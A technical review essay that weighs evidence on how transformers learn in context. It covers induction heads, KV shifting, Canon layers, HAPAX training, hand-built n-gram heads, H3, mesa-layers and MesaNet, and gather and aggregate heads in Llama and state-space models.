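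Xu and colleagues also ran a control that the original test lacked. They generated about 200 pairs of tokens, assigned each pair a fixed third token, and trained models to produce the third after seeing the first two. This task requires memorizing sequences but not looking anything up in the context. KV shifting neither helped nor hurt, so its advantage on the induction task doesn't reflect a general improvement in learning. The control is limited, as Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge, because one ordinary layer can already handle such sequences without KV shifting.

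KV shifting also helped full language models. At 2.9 billion parameters, after 500 billion training tokens, the average score on eight benchmarks was 38.57 with KV shifting and 36.45 without it. At 19 billion parameters, after 200 billion tokens, the scores were 38.83 and 38.06. These gaps are small compared with the fluctuations during training, since the 2.9-billion model without KV shifting gained 2.37 points over its last 80 billion tokens. But models with KV shifting scored higher at all three checkpoints for both sizes, and KV shifting also lowered the training loss of a smaller model in five runs with different random seeds.

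Xu and colleagues take these gains as implicit evidence that induction heads matter for language modelling. The numbers the 2.9-billion-parameter model learned make this less certain. The model has 128 sets of keys and values, each with its own four numbers. In 102 of them, the larger weights on the key and the value fell on the same token, so those sets mostly did not use the shift to look up one token and read its neighbour. Only 17 had the arrangement that induction needs. Those 17 could still account for much of the benefit, but comparing benchmark scores can't establish that they do.

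### Canon layers and gains that induction does not explain

Allen-Zhu, a researcher then at Meta, made local mixing into a general building block. The Canon layer, which Allen-Zhu (2025) introduces in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, adds to each hidden vector a weighted sum of itself and its three predecessors:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i}$$

The weights $w_i$ are trainable vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The name comes from the musical canon, in which a melody returns after a fixed delay. Such a layer can go in four places in a transformer block: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP.

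On a simple test of copying 500 tokens, an ordinary one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128, while a two-layer transformer, or a one-layer transformer with Canon, copied them perfectly at a width of 16. This fits the lower bound by Sanford and colleagues, which allows a single layer to solve an induction task if it is large enough. Allen-Zhu describes how a wide one-layer model could do this by gathering most of the context into one position and doing the matching in the MLP. The smeared-key prediction is therefore about what a small model can learn easily, and a test on a very wide one-layer transformer could find copying without smeared keys.

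Canon layers also helped on tasks where easier induction can't be the main reason. In one, the model sees a set of links between nodes and must name the node $k$ links beyond a given one, without writing out the steps. With $k=1$, this is associative recall. When trained on questions with $k$ up to 8, a 12-layer transformer had almost no success at $k=4$, while the same model with Canon layers answered more than half the questions correctly at $k=8$. Yet in some comparisons, the learning curves for $k=1$ were nearly identical with and without Canon layers.

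If Canon helped only by freeing the layer the model would otherwise use for previous-token heads, putting it in just the first block should capture most of the gain. Allen-Zhu tried this, and it recovered only a small fraction. He proposes that local connections in every block help training build difficult skills on top of easier ones, by letting corrections reach earlier tokens more directly. The first-block result is good evidence against the simpler explanation, though it doesn't prove his. It is also a reason for caution about the KV-shifting benchmarks, because an architecture designed to make induction easier can improve a model for reasons that have little to do with induction.

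The gains persist at larger scales. For Part 4.2 of the series (2025), Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. Transformers with Canon scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher on average across 13 benchmarks than those without it. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer tokens. In an earlier comparison at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation had hidden any such gain. However, the Canon models in the larger runs also applied rotary position encoding, which gives attention information about distance, to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so these runs don't isolate Canon's effect.

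Allen-Zhu lists two open models whose developers have since adopted related designs. The 975-billion-parameter Inkling applies short convolutions to keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to keys.

Part 4.2 also shows that models can have access to neighbouring tokens, which supplies only the first step of induction, and still be unreliable at retrieval. Allen-Zhu tested three families of linear models, which carry the past in a fixed-size state and have built-in short convolutions that mix neighbouring tokens. The models read the birth years of five people, interspersed with unrelated text, and then had to recall the year of the first. With only 500 tokens of unrelated text, every linear model did worse than transformers of its size, with or without Canon.

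### Training without a reward for copying

The smeared-key test and its successors made induction easier to learn. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) instead kept the transformer architecture fixed and removed the reward for induction from training, to see whether a model would still learn new tasks from examples in its prompt. If induction heads provide most of this ability, as Olsson and colleagues broadly claim, it should suffer badly.

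Şahin and colleagues' method, HAPAX, is named after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. During training, it leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the context. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the second "Dursley" is left out of the loss, but the model still receives it as input. They trained two transformers, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

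On repeated sequences of random tokens, the HAPAX model's final copying accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The number of excluded tokens can't explain this, because a third model trained for 5,000 steps with as many tokens excluded at random copied almost as well as the ordinary model. Its accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model at the same step. On their project page (2026), Şahin and colleagues also report that 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one head in the HAPAX model.

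The HAPAX model could still learn tasks from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested this with 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce from its own knowledge, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the HAPAX model. In tasks with few possible answers, however, the right answer often appeared among the examples by chance, and a model could copy it. With examples chosen to exclude the right answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%. Both models acquired the ability to learn from examples at about the same point in training.

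The HAPAX model's lead in the second comparison probably overstates its ability. Its loss counts a token after "Mrs", for example, only if that token hasn't followed "Mrs" before. An induction head's prediction is therefore wrong for every token the loss counts, so training penalizes copying. This penalty helps when the right answer is never among the examples, but hurts when copying an example could give the right answer. On three tasks about whole sentences, the HAPAX model scored 18.1% against the other model's 4.7% when the examples excluded the answer, but 9.4% against 39.2% when they could include it. The results support the conclusion that a model can still learn tasks in context without much copying, but they are weak evidence that suppressing copying improves this learning.

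The same feature of the loss limits what HAPAX can show about the matching half of the induction role, because a model that should avoid repeating a continuation still benefits from finding it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. These heads may have kept the ability to match while reversing its effect. Şahin and colleagues offer another explanation, that some heads tend towards prefix matching from initialization. Under either explanation, HAPAX separates in-context learning from copying much better than from matching.

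Most of these results come from one random seed, although Şahin and colleagues report similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters. They also trained a stricter version that leaves out tokens that continue merely similar pairs, 52.5% of the total. It copied even less, and the ordinary model beat it on 17 of the 24 standard tasks that showed a significant difference. Approximate copying may help with such tasks, or the stricter version may have missed too much other training signal. When the answers were excluded from the examples, the stricter version led on 16 of 26.

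### How much of the 2022 claim survives

The disagreement depends largely on what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens because this covers everything a model gains from context without singling out particular tasks. But natural text often repeats phrases, and induction heads predict those repetitions. In the HAPAX model, this difference appeared to shrink over training even as the model learned tasks from examples. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed an abrupt improvement, and the two models did not differ significantly.

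The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues discovered therefore seems to be mainly the point at which a model learns to copy repeated text. The smeared-key result still holds, but its scope is narrower. In a small transformer, giving each key access to the preceding token is enough to produce the change in a single layer. The KV-shifting and Canon experiments confirm in other models that this access makes copying easier to learn. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models remains well supported if in-context learning means a lower loss later in a text.

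The claim now looks doubtful for learning tasks from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), as summarized by Şahin and colleagues, found that switching off induction heads damaged this ability less than switching off function-vector heads, whose output triggers the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They also found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores early in training later became function-vector heads, so induction heads might still be a necessary stage in forming them. The HAPAX results make this less likely, at least for strong induction heads that copy, because function-vector heads formed anyway and still mattered for the tasks.

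A looser version of the 2022 claim is harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also match similar tokens and predict a similar continuation. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also helped translate between English, French and German. Another such head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category in a classification task. They said these cases only made the claim plausible. Heads that copy concepts still formed under HAPAX, so abstract matching evidently doesn't need strong literal copying first. It's still unclear whether it needs literal matching, because matching was still useful under HAPAX.

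## Building a role in by hand: n-gram heads and other designed layers

Researchers who can describe a component's role precisely enough can build the component by hand instead of training it. Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for neurons in a vision network that respond to curved edges. They set the weights of replacement neurons to match their account of how the originals worked, then put the replacements into the network.

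In *In-Context Language Learning*, a group at MIT added hand-built components to other architectures to test an explanation of why transformers learn from examples in their input better than other models do.

### Learning a language from examples

Associative recall takes only a single lookup, and the MIT group wanted a task closer to picking up the regularities of a text. In their task, a model reads 10 to 20 strings from an artificial language it has never seen and predicts each next symbol. Each language's strings come from its own randomly generated machine with 4 to 12 states. One to four arrows lead from each state to other states, and each arrow is labeled with a symbol. The machine follows arrows at random and outputs their symbols. Arrows with the same symbol can lead to different states, so the last symbol is often not enough to tell which symbols may come next.

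The group scored models by accuracy and total variation distance. Accuracy is how often the model's top choice is a symbol the language allows at that point. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. For example, if the language allows two symbols with probability 0.5 each and the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.3.

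The transformer did much better than the nine other architectures over a range of training-set sizes. Most of the others did worse than simple counting methods unless they had a very large training set. On associative recall with 40 different tokens, by contrast, every architecture except S4, an early SSM, succeeded after 5,000 training examples.

To find out what the transformers were doing, the group first looked at attention patterns in a model with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which gave later layers access to the two tokens before each position. The head in layer 5 then attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. For example, when the input ended in "nh", it attended to the symbols that had followed "nh" earlier. If the model had worked out the machine itself, one might expect this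 head to single out symbols that the machine had written from the same state, but it did not.

The group also trained small networks, called probes, to read statistics from each model's hidden vectors. The probes recovered how frequently a symbol had followed the last one or two symbols more accurately from transformers than from other models, but transformers had no such advantage for raw counts. Finally, the group compared predictions over the first 100 symbols. The predictions of a 12-layer transformer were an average distance of 0.21 from those of a 3-gram model, which predicts from the last two symbols, and 0.31 from those of an algorithm that tries to reconstruct the machine. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that was given only n-gram frequencies and learned how to weight them.

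All three analyses suggest that the transformer uses n-gram heads, but none of them changes anything inside it. A hidden vector can contain a frequency that the model never uses, and two systems can make similar predictions by different means. The study's only intervention was to build the heads and insert them into other models.

### A head with fixed attention

The hand-built head attends equally to every earlier position whose preceding $n$ tokens match the current $n$ tokens. Let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ the model's hidden vector there. In the form that the group's code uses,

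$$A^{(n)}_{tj}\propto\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j<t \text{ and } x_{j-1-i}=x_{t-i}\ \text{ for } i=0,\dots,n-1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{output}_t=W_1h_t+W_2\sum_{j<t}A^{(n)}_{tj}\,h_j$$

Training sets only the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, which determine how the model uses the vectors the head retrieves. It does not affect which positions the head attends to.

Suppose the text so far is a b c d b e a b f a b. The three sizes of head that the group used would then attend as follows:

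| Head | Current tokens | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gram | b | c, e and f, one third each |
| 2-gram | a b | c and f, one half each |
| 3-gram | f a b | nothing, because "f a b" has not occurred before |

The 2-gram head is more selective than the 1-gram head and leaves out e, which followed "d b". When a head finds no match, its weights are all zero and it fetches nothing.

The head compares the original tokens regardless of its layer, so it doesn't need the host to mark each position with the tokens before it. This removes one way for an embedding to fail. But because the head supplies both steps of induction, an improvement in the host doesn't show which step it lacked.

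The hosts were RetNet and GLA. Both use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax so that a fixed-size state can replace the growing list of keys and values. In RetNet old information fades at a fixed rate, while GLA computes the rate from the input. After 2,500 training examples, the results were:

| Model | Distance from true distribution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.392 | 80.0% |
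| RetNet with 1-gram head | 0.310 | 81.4% |
| RetNet with 1- and 2-gram heads | 0.229 | 92.5% |
| RetNet with 1-, 2- and 3-gram heads | 0.217 | 94.0% |
| GLA | 0.624 | 52.6% |
| GLA with 1-gram head | 0.302 | 81.9% |
| GLA with 1- and 2-gram heads | 0.211 | 92.9% |
| GLA with 1-, 2- and 3-gram heads | 0.207 | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 0.203 | 92.6% |

With all three heads, RetNet closed 93% of its gap with the transformer and GLA closed 99%. This is a strong pass, because supplying the one ability said to explain the transformer's advantage nearly removed that advantage. RetNet's accuracy rose by only 1.4 points with the 1-gram head and by another 11 when it could match two tokens, which makes sense for languages in which matching one symbol often isn't enough. But each step also added a head, so these results don't separate the effect of longer matching from that of extra capacity.

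### The control with shorter matches

The experiment on ordinary text dealt with this problem. The MIT group trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens. In each, they replaced the second layer and the second-to-last layer with a group of three n-gram heads, each followed by a small MLP. A group had as many parameters as a standard transformer layer. Perplexity changed as follows:

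| Model | Without n-gram heads | With 1-, 2- and 3-gram heads |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 |
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 |

They also trained a GLA model in which all six inserted heads matched a single token. The full version had the same number of heads, in the same places and with the same parameters, so the two differed only in how many tokens the heads compared. The single-token model's perplexity was 15.54, which is 0.11 points lower than plain GLA's, while the full version's was 0.41 points lower. Roughly three quarters of the full version's improvement therefore depended on longer matches, and extra parameters or the general benefit of having some fixed attention cannot explain that part.

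Few transfer tests have a control that matches the claim this closely. However, it doesn't explain the first 0.11 points, which could come from one-token matching or from anything else the inserted layers changed. A head that attends to random earlier positions would have separated these possibilities. The group ran the control only in GLA, and reports one perplexity per model with no measure of variation between training runs.

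The 1-gram head accounted for most of GLA's improvement on the artificial languages, but about a quarter of its improvement on text. A plausible reason is that a GLA model trained on billions of tokens of text learns to look up single tokens reasonably well without help, and mainly lacks the ability to match longer sequences.

### Why the transformer gained most

Inserting n-gram heads lowered the transformer's perplexity by 1.14 points, compared with 0.69 for RetNet and 0.41 for GLA. The transformer should have gained least if transformers learn better from context because they develop n-gram heads and other models don't.

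The MIT group concludes that current models, at least at this size, are not good at learning n-gram heads from text. This is plausible because induction heads may have formed late in training. If they formed after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as in the models of Olsson and colleagues, the transformer trained without them for about a third to 70% of its 7 billion tokens, while the hand-built heads worked from the first step. The gain would then come partly from this head start and should shrink with longer training. The group planned larger models and longer runs but does not report any.

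The transformer also had the most room to improve, because it started with the highest perplexity of the three. All the models used the same learning rate, which may have suited the transformer less well than the others. Almost any useful addition might help a poorly trained model more than a well trained one.

Without inserted n-gram heads, GLA and RetNet already predicted text better than the transformer, so there was no transformer advantage for the heads to explain. The text experiment therefore supports only the claim that looking up longer matches helps all three architectures. The evidence that n-gram heads account for a gap between architectures comes from the experiment on artificial languages.

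A further possibility is that the heads transformers learn differ from the ones the group built. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what a learned head computes when it compares the last $k$ tokens. In their construction, one head per token in the first layer copies the preceding $k$ tokens into each position. A single head in the second layer then scores every earlier position $s$ by adding up a weight $\beta_r$ for each place $r$ at which the tokens before it agree with the current ones. Because of the softmax, these scores turn into exponential weights:

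$$w_s=\exp\Bigl(\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{matches at }s}\beta_r\Bigr),\qquad P(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V|+\sum_{s:\,x_s=m}w_s}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_s w_s}$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability of symbol $m$ and $|V|$ is the number of symbols. The terms with $\kappa$ appear only if the text begins with a start token. A head can put some fixed attention on that token, which in effect adds the same small count to every symbol, including those that have not yet occurred.

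This example uses the earlier string with $k=2$, no start token, and weights that multiply $w_s$ by 10 for each matching token. The positions of c and f match in both places and get 100 each. The position of e matches in one place and gets 10. The six other candidate positions match nowhere and get 1 each. The model gives c and f about 46% each and e about 5%, and splits the remaining 3% among the other symbols. The fixed 2-gram head would give c and f half each and e nothing.

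If the $\beta_r$ are very large, partial matches stop mattering and the learned head becomes the fixed one. At moderate values, it combines evidence from longer and shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did to handle sequences they had rarely seen. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers, including fully standard ones, on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the last $k$, and found the attention patterns that the construction predicts. The trained models matched or beat classical counting methods.

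The hand-built head is thus a simplified version of the role. The MIT group's models may have made up for this, since heads of three lengths followed by learned matrices let a host do its own blending. But their success shows only that exact counts are a sufficient ingredient, not that a transformer counts exactly. The construction also suggests why transformers might benefit from extra heads, because comparing three tokens takes three copying heads in the layers below, and a small model may not devote many heads to this.

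### H3, a layer designed to pass a recall test

Researchers had built recall into an SSM before the n-gram heads. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, asked why SSMs predicted text worse than transformers. They drew on the argument by Olsson and colleagues that retrieval tasks of the induction kind account for most in-context learning. Existing SSMs did badly on these tasks, so they designed a layer, H3, to perform them. For the simplest case, in which each head handles one number per token, it computes

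$$\text{output}=Q\odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\bigl(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\bigr)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are projections of the input that play the parts of query, key and value, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose the model must remember that 3 follows a:

1. The shift SSM holds the last few keys. When the model reads 3, this SSM can still put out the key of a.
2. Multiplying by $V$ lets the value of 3 through only if the preceding token was a.
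3. The diagonal SSM stores what gets through and keeps putting it out for the rest of the text.
4. Multiplying by $Q$ blocks the stored value until a comes round again.

These are the two steps of induction, without any softmax attention.

On associative recall with sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10, a two-layer H3 model reached 99.8% accuracy and attention reached 100%. Two earlier SSMs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, reached 86.0% and 78.0%. In a second task, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. H3 and attention both scored 100%, while S4D scored 35.6% and Gated State Spaces scored 6.8%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing.

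The improvement also appeared on text. With about 125 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D. Fu and colleagues also trained versions of H3 and Gated State Spaces with two attention layers, which reached 19.6 and 19.8 respectively. H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2, as we would expect if the lead came mainly from something attention also provides.

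The later test by Arora and colleagues went very differently. They used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and gave the model 32 key–value pairs to remember. The probability that H3 assigned to the right answer, by the width of the model, was:

| Width | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

A model that spread its probability evenly over the 32 values in its input would assign 3.1% to the correct one. H3 assigned less than that. This suggests that it never learned the task properly, since a model that merely confused some of the entries in its memory should still favour values from the input.

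Longer inputs probably don't explain the difference, since H3 was one of the architectures that succeeded after 5,000 examples in the MIT group's version of associative recall, which had sequences of 382 tokens. That version had a vocabulary of only 40, and vocabulary size is the more likely cause. The MIT group mentions parallel work in which architectures differed more once the vocabulary exceeded 1,000 tokens. A layer can set aside part of its state for each possible key when there are ten tokens, as the example with a and 3 suggests, but with thousands it needs a general way of comparing any key with any query. H3 also did better on Associative Treecall, where Arora and colleagues used a vocabulary of 20. When they tested models on query-answer combinations missing from training, H3 beat Mamba at three of five widths.

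The set-up may have made H3 look worse than it is. Arora and colleagues mistakenly gave every architecture position embeddings, vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence, and later found that SSMs generally do worse with them.

A survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), identifies a more basic limitation that remained in SSMs of H3's generation, the fixed update rule that Mamba later replaced. This can't fully explain H3's failure, because Based, which combines short convolutions with linear attention, also has a fixed update rule and reached 98.9% on the test that H3 failed. Like H3, Based uses a short window over recent tokens followed by a lookup in a running sum, but it puts them in separate layers and computes the match between query and key in a way that approximates softmax. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters.

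H3's failure is therefore evidence only about its own implementation, since other models perform the same role successfully on the same task. It also shows that the original synthetic test was too easy to support a claim about recall in general. Models without the designed mechanism had already scored 78% and 86% on it, so H3's 99.8% was less impressive than it looked. Hazy Research, the Stanford lab H3's developers belonged to, reached a similar view. Its *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) describes training 17 language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and finding that gated convolutions, the broad class that includes H3, struggle with recall on real text. The lab says it spent weeks adjusting its own associative recall task because it is hard to know which synthetic task is right.

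### Attention as a learning step

N-gram heads and H3 both build in a lookup. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed that attention layers can also fit a small model to the context. They trained transformers on sequences of vectors $s_1,s_2,\dots$ from simple dynamical systems. In the simplest kind, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence has its own random matrix, so a transformer can't memorize the matrix in training and has to estimate it from the earlier vectors in the sequence.

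The standard method is least squares. It chooses the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes the squared error on the transitions so far:

$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{i<t}\lVert s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\rVert^2$$

One can approach the minimum by gradient descent. Starting from $\Phi=0$, a single step of size $\eta$ gives $\Phi=\eta\sum_{i<t} s_{i+1}s_i^{\top}$, and the resulting prediction for the next vector is

$$\Phi s_t=\eta\sum_{i<t}s_{i+1}\,(s_i^{\top}s_t)$$

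A linear attention layer computes this if its query is $s_t$, its keys are the earlier vectors and its values are their successors. One layer can therefore carry out one learning step, and a stack can carry out several. Von Oswald and colleagues call such a learning procedure a mesa-optimizer because training produces it as a by-product, without anyone programming it in.

Like induction, the least-squares procedure needs each position to hold a vector together with its predecessor. In trained transformers, the first attention layer provided this, and a linear readout could recover the previous vector from its output almost perfectly. Induction then relies on the closest match, which requires the sharp focus of softmax, while least squares uses all the pairs. The researchers replaced softmax layers one at a time with linear imitations. Replacing any layer after the first hardly changed performance,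 provided the vectors had enough dimensions, but the first layer needed softmax. On these tasks, the transformers shared the first step of induction but probably not the second.

To test the idea by construction, the researchers built a layer that solves the least-squares problem outright. Their mesa-layer computes

$$\hat\Phi_t=\Bigl(\sum_{i\le t}v_ik_i^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i\le t}k_ik_i^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad \text{output}_t=\hat\Phi_t\,q_t$$

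The term with $\lambda$ keeps the solution stable. As an example with single numbers, let the keys be 1 and 2, their values 2 and 4, and the query 3. The rule is to double, so the answer should be 6. Linear attention adds up each value times its key and multiplies the sum by the query, which gives $(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)\cdot3=30$. Getting 6 would require scaling this by one fifth, and the right factor changes with the keys. Ignoring $\lambda$, the inverse in the mesa-layer divides by $1^2+2^2=5$, which gives 6.

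The researchers reasoned that if ordinary transformers approximate this solution over many layers, a layer that reaches it in one step should improve them. A model with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer beat ordinary transformers with seven attention layers on all three types of system they tried, and the ordinary models came closer to its performance as they got deeper. Models made only of mesa-layers generally did worse than the mixed one, which fits the idea that the model must first put neighbouring vectors together.

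Passing this test is limited evidence, because the layer would probably have helped whatever ordinary transformers do inside. For the easiest systems, least squares is the statistically best method given enough structure in the inputs, so a layer that performs it should do well. Other results in the paper are more direct evidence about ordinary models. A trained single layer of linear attention converged to the same loss as one gradient step. Ordinary transformers with three and seven attention layers improved with context almost exactly as three and seven steps of a theoretical algorithm did, although the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the transformers.

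The account also predicts that the trained transformers will make a characteristic mistake when given a list of inputs and answers, $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2$ and so on. Because they pair every vector with its successor, they should also treat each answer as if it determined the next input, and these false pairs should raise the error at first. In the researchers' tests, the error did rise briefly before it fell, as it did for a plain least-squares program that used the same pairs.

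### From dynamical systems to text

All of this concerns sequences of continuous vectors that follow simple rules. Words are discrete, and the next word is rarely close to a linear function of the last. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their data are far from language and call for more work outside this controlled setting. On discrete sequences, evidence from the MIT group and from D'Angelo and colleagues favours smoothed counting over least squares. A transformer may well learn whichever procedure suits its training data.

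The original layer had to process tokens one after another, which made training about ten times slower at 400 million parameters. Its perplexity was also about 3.2 points worse, because it could not learn to forget old context. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) added forgetting and replaced the exact inverse with a solver that approaches the solution in up to 30 steps and can process many tokens in parallel. These changes made it possible to test the idea on text at a larger scale, with models of up to a billion parameters. All the models compared used the same data in the same order and the same architecture apart from this layer, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each.

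The comparison contains a natural control. With zero solver steps, the new layer reduces to gated linear attention, the GLA of the earlier experiment. For models with a billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, the results were:

| Measure | GLA | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the training corpus's held-out text | 10.99 | 10.83 | not compared here |
| Recall from context | 39.6% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
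| Reasoning tasks that need long context | 44.3% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 7.3% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

Solving the least-squares problem helped on every measure, most clearly in learning to unscramble words from examples, where MesaNet also beat the transformer. The transformer remained better at translation from examples. The trained MesaNet evidently relies on the solver. When the researchers cut the number of solver steps equally in all heads, predictions got worse, especially late in a text, where there is more to fit. Stopping each calculation once it was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine steps without making predictions worse.

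These results are good evidence that fitting a linear model to the context is useful in a language model, but little evidence that ordinary transformers do the same. The transformer's lead of more than ten points in recall suggests that its attention does something that least squares does not replace. MesaNet and the other recurrent models also predicted better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. If the transformer mainly relied on approximate solving, an exact solver should gain most from a long context. MesaNet's fixed-size state could explain both shortcomings. The layer also needed forgetting, which the original hypothesis gave no reason to expect. Without it, the layer was a poor language model, despite having done so well on dynamical systems.

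## Moving attention heads into state-space models

Researchers can move a trained attention head into a state-space model (SSM) instead of building a layer by hand. Bick and colleagues did this in 2025 to explain why SSMs matched transformers on many tests of knowledge but fell behind on another, MMLU, unless they trained for much longer.

The difference lies in the test format. The tests on which SSMs did well compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each possible answer. In MMLU, the model is given a question with four options and has to output the letter of the right one. It must therefore identify the right answer and then retrieve the matching letter from the prompt. Bick and colleagues argue that SSMs mainly struggle with the second step, and that a handful of heads perform it.

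### Gather heads and aggregate heads

One MMLU question asks for the central node of a Wi-Fi network. The options, each on its own line, are A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP and D. Access Port, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". In the account that Bick and colleagues give, two heads in different layers find the letter:

1. A gather head condenses each option into one token. At the line break after "B. Access Point", it attends to the tokens of that line, so this position now carries information about both the letter and the text.
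2. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks. It gives most of its weight to the one whose option fits the question, and brings the letter B to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

Like induction, this mechanism combines a local step with a lookup. The gather head ties a letter to its text, much as a previous-token head ties B to the A before it, but it condenses a whole segment instead of a single token. Lieberum and colleagues described such heads in 2023 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer, but only for multiple-choice questions. The newer claims are that the pair of heads also retrieves other things from context, such as dictionary entries, and that SSMs learn the mechanism too.

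To find the heads, Bick and colleagues removed the layers of Llama-3.1-8B one after another, starting from the last. Scores on six knowledge benchmarks declined steadily, but the MMLU score stayed high until they removed layer 17 of 32 (counting from 0). They therefore kept layers 0 to 17 as a pruned model. Removing single layers from it showed that MMLU depended on both layer 16 and layer 17. They then switched off every head in these two layers except head 22 in layer 16, the gather head, and head 24 in layer 17, the aggregate head. The pruned model still scored 66% on MMLU, about 98% of the full model's score, but averaged only 39% on the knowledge benchmarks, compared with 69% for the full model.

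They repeated the procedure with two SSMs. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, and Falcon-Mamba-7B is a first-generation Mamba model trained without Llama. Llamba needed one gather head and two aggregate heads. Falcon-Mamba has thousands of small channels in each layer instead of a few dozen heads, and it needed four of each. The MMLU scores, with 25% expected from guessing, were:

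| Kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate heads | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Gather heads only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Aggregate heads only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

The Llama column fits a two-step process well, since neither head helps without the other. The SSM columns fit it less well. Compared with having neither group in Falcon-Mamba, the gather channels alone add about 14 points to the score, the aggregate channels alone add 11, and both together add 27. If one group only prepared the input for the other, neither should help much by itself. Channels in earlier layers may already do some of the gathering, or the two groups may partly do the same job.

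A masking test addressed this more directly. An SSM has no attention weights, but one can write its layers as mixing matrices and set chosen entries to zero. In the pruned models, Bick and colleagues allowed the gather heads to move information only within an option and to its last token, and the aggregate heads to read only those last tokens. They report that all three models kept their MMLU accuracy. The selected heads therefore don't need any other route between positions, as the account predicts. However, the mask didn't restrict earlier layers, so the test can't show that all the gathering takes place in these heads. The SSM heads also had blurrier patterns than Llama's, with weight leaking across the edges of the options and onto tokens next to the correct line break.

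Arora and colleagues drew a different conclusion about SSM retrieval from small models trained on synthetic tasks.

### How much the pruned model exaggerates

Pruning makes a component's role easier to see, partly because it removes other components that could fill that role. In the intact Llama-3.1-8B, single heads matter less. Bick and colleagues gave the model a dictionary of 20 words with a number for each, then asked for one of the numbers. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads could do much of the retrieval. When they disabled ten retrieval heads in the intact model, its MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 61.9%, and to 38.1% with 20 disabled, while its knowledge score fell by less than four points.

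They chose those heads by switching off each one in turn on the dictionary task. However, their printed list of Llama-3.1-8B's 50 most important heads probably belongs to a smaller model. No head number in the list exceeds 23, while the heads in Llama-3.1-8B are numbered up to 31. The list also contains no head from layer 17, although the text cites it as evidence for heads 24 and 27 in that layer. If the list does belong to another model, it's unclear which heads they disabled in the ten-head and 20-head runs. They identified the heads for the pruning experiment separately, so this problem doesn't affect it.

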